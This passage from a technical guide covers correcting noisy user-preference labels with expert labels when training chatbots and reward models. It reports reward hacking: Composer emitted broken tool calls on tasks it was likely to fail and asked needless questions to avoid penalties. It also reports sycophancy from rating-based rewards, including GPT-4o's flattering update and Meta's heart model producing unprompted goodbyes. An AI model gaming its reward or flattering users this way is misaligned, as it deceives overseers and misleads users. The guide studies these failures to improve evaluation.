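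A loss that relies on the model's confidence can make a mistake that many users share worse. If users choose a flattering answer over a more accurate one in 70 of 100 pairs, plain DPO learns a margin of 0.85 in favour of flattery. The 30 correct votes now contradict the model, so they look like flipped labels. If the loss halves their weight, the flattering answers have 82% of the remaining weight and the margin grows to 1.54, which makes the correct votes look even more like flipped labels on the next pass.

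Cho's and Luo's groups both recognise the problem. Cho and colleagues warn that the margin may mislead when the chatbot and its starting model share systematic errors. As a check, they showed that a separate reward model also tended to reject the labels of pairs with a high flip share, but that reward model may share the same biases. The proof by Luo and colleagues requires the first DPO fit to point in roughly the right direction. They note that even a minority of flips can prevent this if they depend on features of the pair.

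Learning how far to trust each source doesn't solve the problem either. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) give each annotator a trust value that multiplies the difference between the two options' scores. A negative value reverses the annotator's labels. Changing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves all predictions unchanged, so the labels alone can't show which version is right. In simulations with three reliable annotators and one who always favoured the worse option, the method found the right version in all 200 runs. With one reliable annotator and three hostile ones, it found the reversed version every time.

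Expert labels can establish whether a user signal is mostly right or mostly wrong. A developer could treat experts as one source with a fixed positive trust value, and each combination of user signal and topic as another source. The simulations did not test this setup, and it would require expert labels on every topic where users might be mostly wrong.

None of the experiments with new losses for language models measured how well the loss corrects real users' mistakes. In all six studies, the researchers reversed labels themselves. Luo's, Cho's and Sun's groups reversed them at random, and Yang's group did so in one of several tests. Xu's group made the errors depend on content, and Pan's group also injected errors into curated data. Yang's group used real public votes from Reddit and Shen's group used votes from Chatbot Arena, but both treated the original votes as correct and added errors.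 Real feedback contains mistakes that many users share, which these tests mostly leave out, so the large gains may not carry over to it.

### Choosing a loss

The choice depends mainly on what the expert set has shown about where the errors are.

| What the developer knows | Reasonable choice | What the expert set supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The flip rate is similar everywhere | Forward correction with one rate | The rate |
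| The rate differs between a few large groups | Forward correction with a rate for each group | The rates, with pairs ignored where the rate may be one half or more |
| Errors vary with features such as length | A flip probability for each pair | Labels for fitting the regression |
| Errors seem scattered, but the rate is unknown | RW-DPO, compared with plain DPO | A check on the labels it doubts |
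| Many pairs have no better response | Remove ties, or try PLC-DPO | The share of ties |
| The total error rate for single responses is known, but not where the errors are | SelectiveRM | The share of data to keep |
| Someone may be voting dishonestly | Soft-Trim-K, after investigating suspicious accounts | A rough upper limit on the number of flips |
| Most users make the same mistake | No loss that relies on user labels alone | Replacement labels for those items |

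Forward correction is the best starting point when the developer has measured the noise rate, because it is simple and its assumption is easy to check. Before adopting a more complicated loss, the developer should have experts judge a random sample of the pairs that the loss ignores, weakens or reverses. If the experts agree with most of those user labels, the loss is discarding good information, even if the resulting chatbot scores higher on a reward model.

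## Checking the trained model against held-out expert labels

A loss can work as designed and still produce a model that repeats users' mistakes, so the developer tests the trained model on expert labels that were not used to fit or choose the correction. Suppose the developer held back another 200 rated responses, in addition to the 600 in the thumbs example and with the same mix of topics.

The held-out expert labels can test a reward model directly, because the model can score the same logged responses that the experts judged. A chatbot writes new responses, so experts also have to judge a sample of those.

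### Accuracy overall and by topic

The developer first counts how often the model and the expert give the same label. Testing on user labels instead can favour the worse model. In the thumbs example, a model that reproduced every thumb would match 100% of the user labels and 75% of the expert labels. A model that always matched the experts would match only 75% of the user labels, so a developer testing on user labels would reject it.

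A score also needs a floor and a ceiling for comparison. Since 60% of the responses are good, a model that labels every response good scores 60%. If the experts are wrong on a random 10% of items, a perfect model scores about 90%. The ceiling can be much lower on some topics. Jafari and colleagues argue that when experts agree as little as the psychiatrists did, a label is more likely to reflect the rater's own framework than the quality of the response. A score of 65% might therefore be near the ceiling for replies about suicide, though it would be a clear failure for arithmetic.

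Overall accuracy can hide a failure on one topic. About 67 of the 200 test items are health questions. If the model matches experts on 90% of the general questions and half of the health questions, its overall accuracy is 77%, although its health labels are no better than chance. With 67 items, the margin of error is about 12 points, which is small enough to detect a failure on one topic but too large to rank topics that differ by a few points. The developer should also count how many bad responses the model labels as good, and test refusals separately, since WildReward's errors on refusals barely showed in its other results.

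If anyone will read the model's scores as probabilities, the scores need checking against expert preferences too. Among 50 pairs where the model gives one response a 90% chance of being better, experts should prefer that response in about 45. If they prefer it in only 35, the model is overconfident.

### Comparison with simpler training

To see whether the correction helped, the developer should train the same model twice more, once on the uncorrected user labels and once on the 600 expert labels used for fitting, and compare the accuracy of all three versions on the same 200 items.

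Suppose the corrected version scores 80% on 200 items and the uncorrected one 75%. The margin of error on that 5-point difference depends on how often the two versions disagree. If they give different labels on 30 items, with the corrected version right on 20 and the uncorrected one right on 10, the margin is 5.3 points, so the improvement could still be due to chance. Comparing the versions item by item is useful because treating the scores as coming from separate samples would give a wider margin of 8.2 points. Repeating each training run with a few random seeds shows how much the scores vary for reasons unrelated to the labels.

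If the corrected version does no better than the uncorrected one, the developer has no reason to keep the correction step. If the version trained only on expert labels does as well as the corrected one, the user labels have added nothing that the test can detect, however many there are. The results may differ by topic. If user labels improve accuracy on general questions but reduce it on health questions, the developer can keep the general labels and drop the health ones.

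### A sweep over the flip rate

If the loss uses ε, the developer trains versions of the model with several values near the estimate and compares them on the fitting part of the expert set. Choosing the best version on the test items would exaggerate its score.

The order of two responses should hardly change with ε under uniform noise, so the ordinary logarithmic loss on the expert labels is more informative than accuracy. Take again the kind of pair on which 80% of target judgements favour A, with a true flip rate of 10.5%. If the expert labels match the target, the average loss after forward correction would be:

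| Assumed flip rate | Loss on expert labels |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.511 |
| 5% | 0.504 |
| 10.5% | 0.500 |
| 15% | 0.506 |
| 20% | 0.540 |
| 25% | 0.751 |

The curve is so flat near the correct rate that 200 labels would not be enough to reliably distinguish 10.5% from no correction, though they would be enough to show clearly that an assumed rate of 25% is too high. The sweep can therefore catch large overestimates, but it can't replace measuring ε from agreement.

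A best value far from the estimate suggests that something is wrong. If a much higher value scores best, the expert sample may not represent the training data, or the loss may be helping for reasons unrelated to flips. If zero scores best, the user errors may be concentrated in a few kinds of pair, or the expert labels may contain errors. For example, if 10% of the expert labels were wrong at random, experts would favour A 74% of the time, almost exactly as often as users do, and making no correction would look best.

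### Items where the model agrees with users against experts

At 75% agreement, users and experts disagree on about 50 of the 200 test items. The developer should count how often the model gives the user's label on these items, then read every such case. A model that matches users on 40 of the 50 has mostly learned to reproduce their errors. If it matches them on 15, what the cases have in common matters more than how many there are. Scattered cases may include honest differences and a few expert errors, but if 12 of the 15 were reassuring answers to health questions, that would point to a shared mistake that the correction missed.

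Someone reading the cases where users and experts disagree will sometimes decide that the user was right. The developer can record that and improve the instructions for experts, but shouldn't change the test score, because reviewing only the disagreements favours users.

Logged responses also can't show what happens once a chatbot is trained to get high scores from the reward model. A reward model may rank ordinary answers well but give its highest scores to strange ones. *PPE*, a benchmark reviewed in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), tests whether measurements of a reward model predict results after training. Best-of-N sampling is a check that takes less compute. A chatbot writes N answers to each prompt, and the reward model picks one. Experts then compare the chosen answers with randomly picked ones, without knowing which are which. If the reward score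 rises with N while the experts' ratings stall or fall, the reward model is rewarding something the experts don't value.

Sharma and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 synthetic prompts written to draw out answers that take over a person's judgement, with 32 answers to each. Choosing answers by the preference model's score didn't substantially raise the share of such answers, as choosing by raw thumbs ratings might have, but it didn't substantially lower it either. Another language model graded the answers, and the researchers found its grades noisy, so they could have missed a small effect.

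### Meta's reward model for hearts

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* shows that a model can predict users well without passing any of these checks. Han and colleagues tested their heart-predicting model on 5,000 conversations that took place after the last training example. The model scored a message that received a heart higher than one that didn't about 85% of the time.

The correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which live users gave hearts comes from a separate test, in which ten chatbot versions answered the same 10,000 prompts. Ten versions is a small sample, but even the lower end of the 95% interval is about 0.80. Both tests, however, used users' hearts as the correct answer.

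The team then trained chatbots on a mixture of three rewards. The helpfulness and safety rewards came from annotators' preferences, and the third was the heart prediction. Three versions differed only in the weight on this third reward, and each answered at least a million live prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
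| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The heaviest weighting raised hearts by 28%, from about 100 to 128 in every 100,000 messages. Helpfulness fell, and the chatbot broke safety rules slightly more often. The helpfulness scores come from the reward model trained on annotators' judgements, so they only indirectly measure what experts would think of the new answers.

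The chatbot also began to close conversations for no reason. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times and got a goodbye each time. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received a heart in the training data. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. Average length changed by only 1% or 2%, so the usual test for a bias towards long answers would not have detected a problem.

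The heart model also gave low scores to valid refusals. Han and colleagues tried using a small safety classifier to filter out the training examples responsible, but the bias barely shrank. They left most of the data in and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), a later paper on training medical chatbots, criticises the approach for struggling with conflicts between safety and user satisfaction. The rise of about 1.4 points in violations is consistent with this criticism, though Han and colleagues give no margin of error.

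A model's accuracy at predicting user feedback is not evidence that it agrees with experts. The heart model could score well on both tests by recognising warm language and farewells, and the researchers found it poor at telling factual answers from false ones. They recommend using it to block a release only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety. Having experts judge a few hundred of its highest-scoring messages would have shown how many were also good answers.

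### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By April 27, the company had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's system prompt. The next day it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

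According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users in A/B tests seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not test for sycophancy, and the company launched the update because of the users' response. It later called the launch the wrong decision.

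OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, better use of memory and fresher data, might each have contributed. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift, but also that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly. In a shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

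Employees gave the *New York Times* a stronger account. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that internal teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked, and that users in the A/B test had been more likely to return each day. But chief executive Sam Altman described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, and these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. The reward added in April therefore can't explain the whole problem, though earlier versions may have used thumbs ratings in other ways.

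Expert labels could have quantified the testers' unease about the new version. Suppose the old and new versions each answered 200 real requests for personal advice, and experts who didn't know which version wrote an answer marked whether it endorsed the user's view without good reason. If the rate rose from 10% to 20%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 percentage points, so the increase would be hard to dismiss as a matter of taste. Collecting users' votes on the same answers would have shown how often users preferred answers that experts faulted.

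To learn how much the reward from thumbs feedback contributed to sycophancy, OpenAI would also have needed an otherwise identical model trained without it, as Meta had. OpenAI's account includes no such comparison. Experts would have had to look for sycophancy specifically, since general questions about quality might have missed it. They would also have had to measure how often the new model was sycophantic as well as how much that had changed, because the March version was already too flattering. Even then, judging single answers might not reveal harm that builds up over weeks of conversation.

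OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. This policy gives expert judgement more authority, but a vague complaint from experts is still easier to overrule than a measured failure rate.

### How companies described their use of feedback in 2026

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the most direct use of user feedback. Cursor, which makes a code editor with an AI agent called Composer, turns users' responses into rewards and can release a retrained model as often as every five hours. Automated tests check each version for serious regressions. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

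Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards. The company had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, such as a malformed command to read a file, so the model learned to produce a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. It later learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues caught the second problem by tracking how often the model edited code, and changed the reward. They argue that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. A comparison with experts would test whether the reward does capture this. Fewer complaints could also mean that users had missed more errors.

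Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (April 2026) describes a more cautious use of feedback. Researchers took conversations that users had shared through the thumbs buttons, picked those in which older models had been sycophantic, and had new models continue them. The feedback supplied difficult test cases, and a separate grader judged the new answers. In a broader sample of requests for guidance, the same kind of grader found sycophancy in 9% of conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The grader was a language model, and people verified only a small subset of its verdicts.

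Anthropic's training data may also include user data from feedback or bug reports, according to its Transparency Hub, but the company doesn't explain there how it uses the ratings.

OpenAI's March 2026 policy, *How your data is used to improve model performance*, says that the company trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations to improve it, unless they opt out. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that hundreds of contractors rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real prompts for OpenAI, partly to make it less sycophantic, and that Anthropic confirmed it also uses human review. Reviewers like these could supply expert labels if they judged a random sample of the replies that users had rated, but they would be reading private conversations. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal details first but acknowledges that some get through.

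None of the three companies seems to have published how often its user feedback agrees with expert judgement.

### Why error rates go out of date

An error rate is specific to the users, responses and interface it was measured on. The simplest way it can change is for people to ask about different topics. In the thumbs example, if health questions grew from a third of ratings to half, agreement with experts would fall from 75% to about 68%, even if nobody judged any differently. The developer can correct for this by reweighting the existing results to the new mix of topics.

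Reweighting isn't enough when behaviour within a topic changes. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 rated Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Signs that a conversation might distort someone's beliefs, values or actions became more common, though they stayed below 10%. The riskiest topics took up a growing share of the ratings, but the signs also became more common within those topics. The researchers could not identify the cause. Users may have become more willing to reveal that they were vulnerable, or different people may have started giving feedback. As models make fewer basic mistakes, ratings prompted by those mistakes may become rarer, and other ratings would then make up a larger share.

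Training on user labels can make the labels worse. If users tend to upvote a certain kind of bad answer, the new chatbot will produce more answers of that kind, and the label error rate measured before training will be too low for its responses. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) deals with this by collecting new grades on the latest model's answers every few hundred training steps and updating the reward model with them. A stronger language model provided the expert grades in those experiments, which made frequent grading practical. Human experts can't keep up with that pace, or with a release every five hours, but they can judge answers from selected versions.

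Product changes can alter what a rating means. If a developer moves the thumbs-down button into a menu, perhaps only very annoyed users will look for it. Cursor expects its feedback to become less frequent but clearer as its agent takes on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. An error rate measured before such changes would not reflect them.

### Scheduling fresh expert samples

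Regular samples catch gradual changes, and extra samples should follow events likely to change the error rate. The numbers below would suit the thumbs example.

| When | What experts judge |
|---|---|
| Every month | 100 randomly drawn rated responses, and 30 old ones mixed in without notice |
| Before a major release | 200 answers from the new version and 200 from the old one, to the same prompts |
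| After a change to the rating buttons, or the arrival of a new group of users | 300 new ratings from the affected part of the product |
| When the share of thumbs-up shifts unexpectedly | Extra items from the topics where it shifted |

One month's 100 items are enough to detect only a large change in agreement. When they are compared with the original 600, the margin of error on the change is about 9 points, and it falls to 6 after three months. A developer who needs to detect smaller changes has to pay for more labels or wait longer.

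The 30 old items show whether the experts have changed their standards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists annotator drift among the common sources of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. If experts become stricter, users will appear to have become more generous. Repeated expert labels for the same responses can distinguish a change in the experts from a change in the users, although detecting a modest shift will take several months of labels.

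When agreement changes by more than the margin of error, the developer should re-estimate the transition matrix or flip rate from recent items and repeat the comparison with uncorrected training. Older expert labels can still help to train a model that recognises good answers, but they shouldn't be used to estimate the current error rate. After using test items to choose between versions, the developer can add them to the fitting set and should run the next test on conversations that took place after the latest training data.
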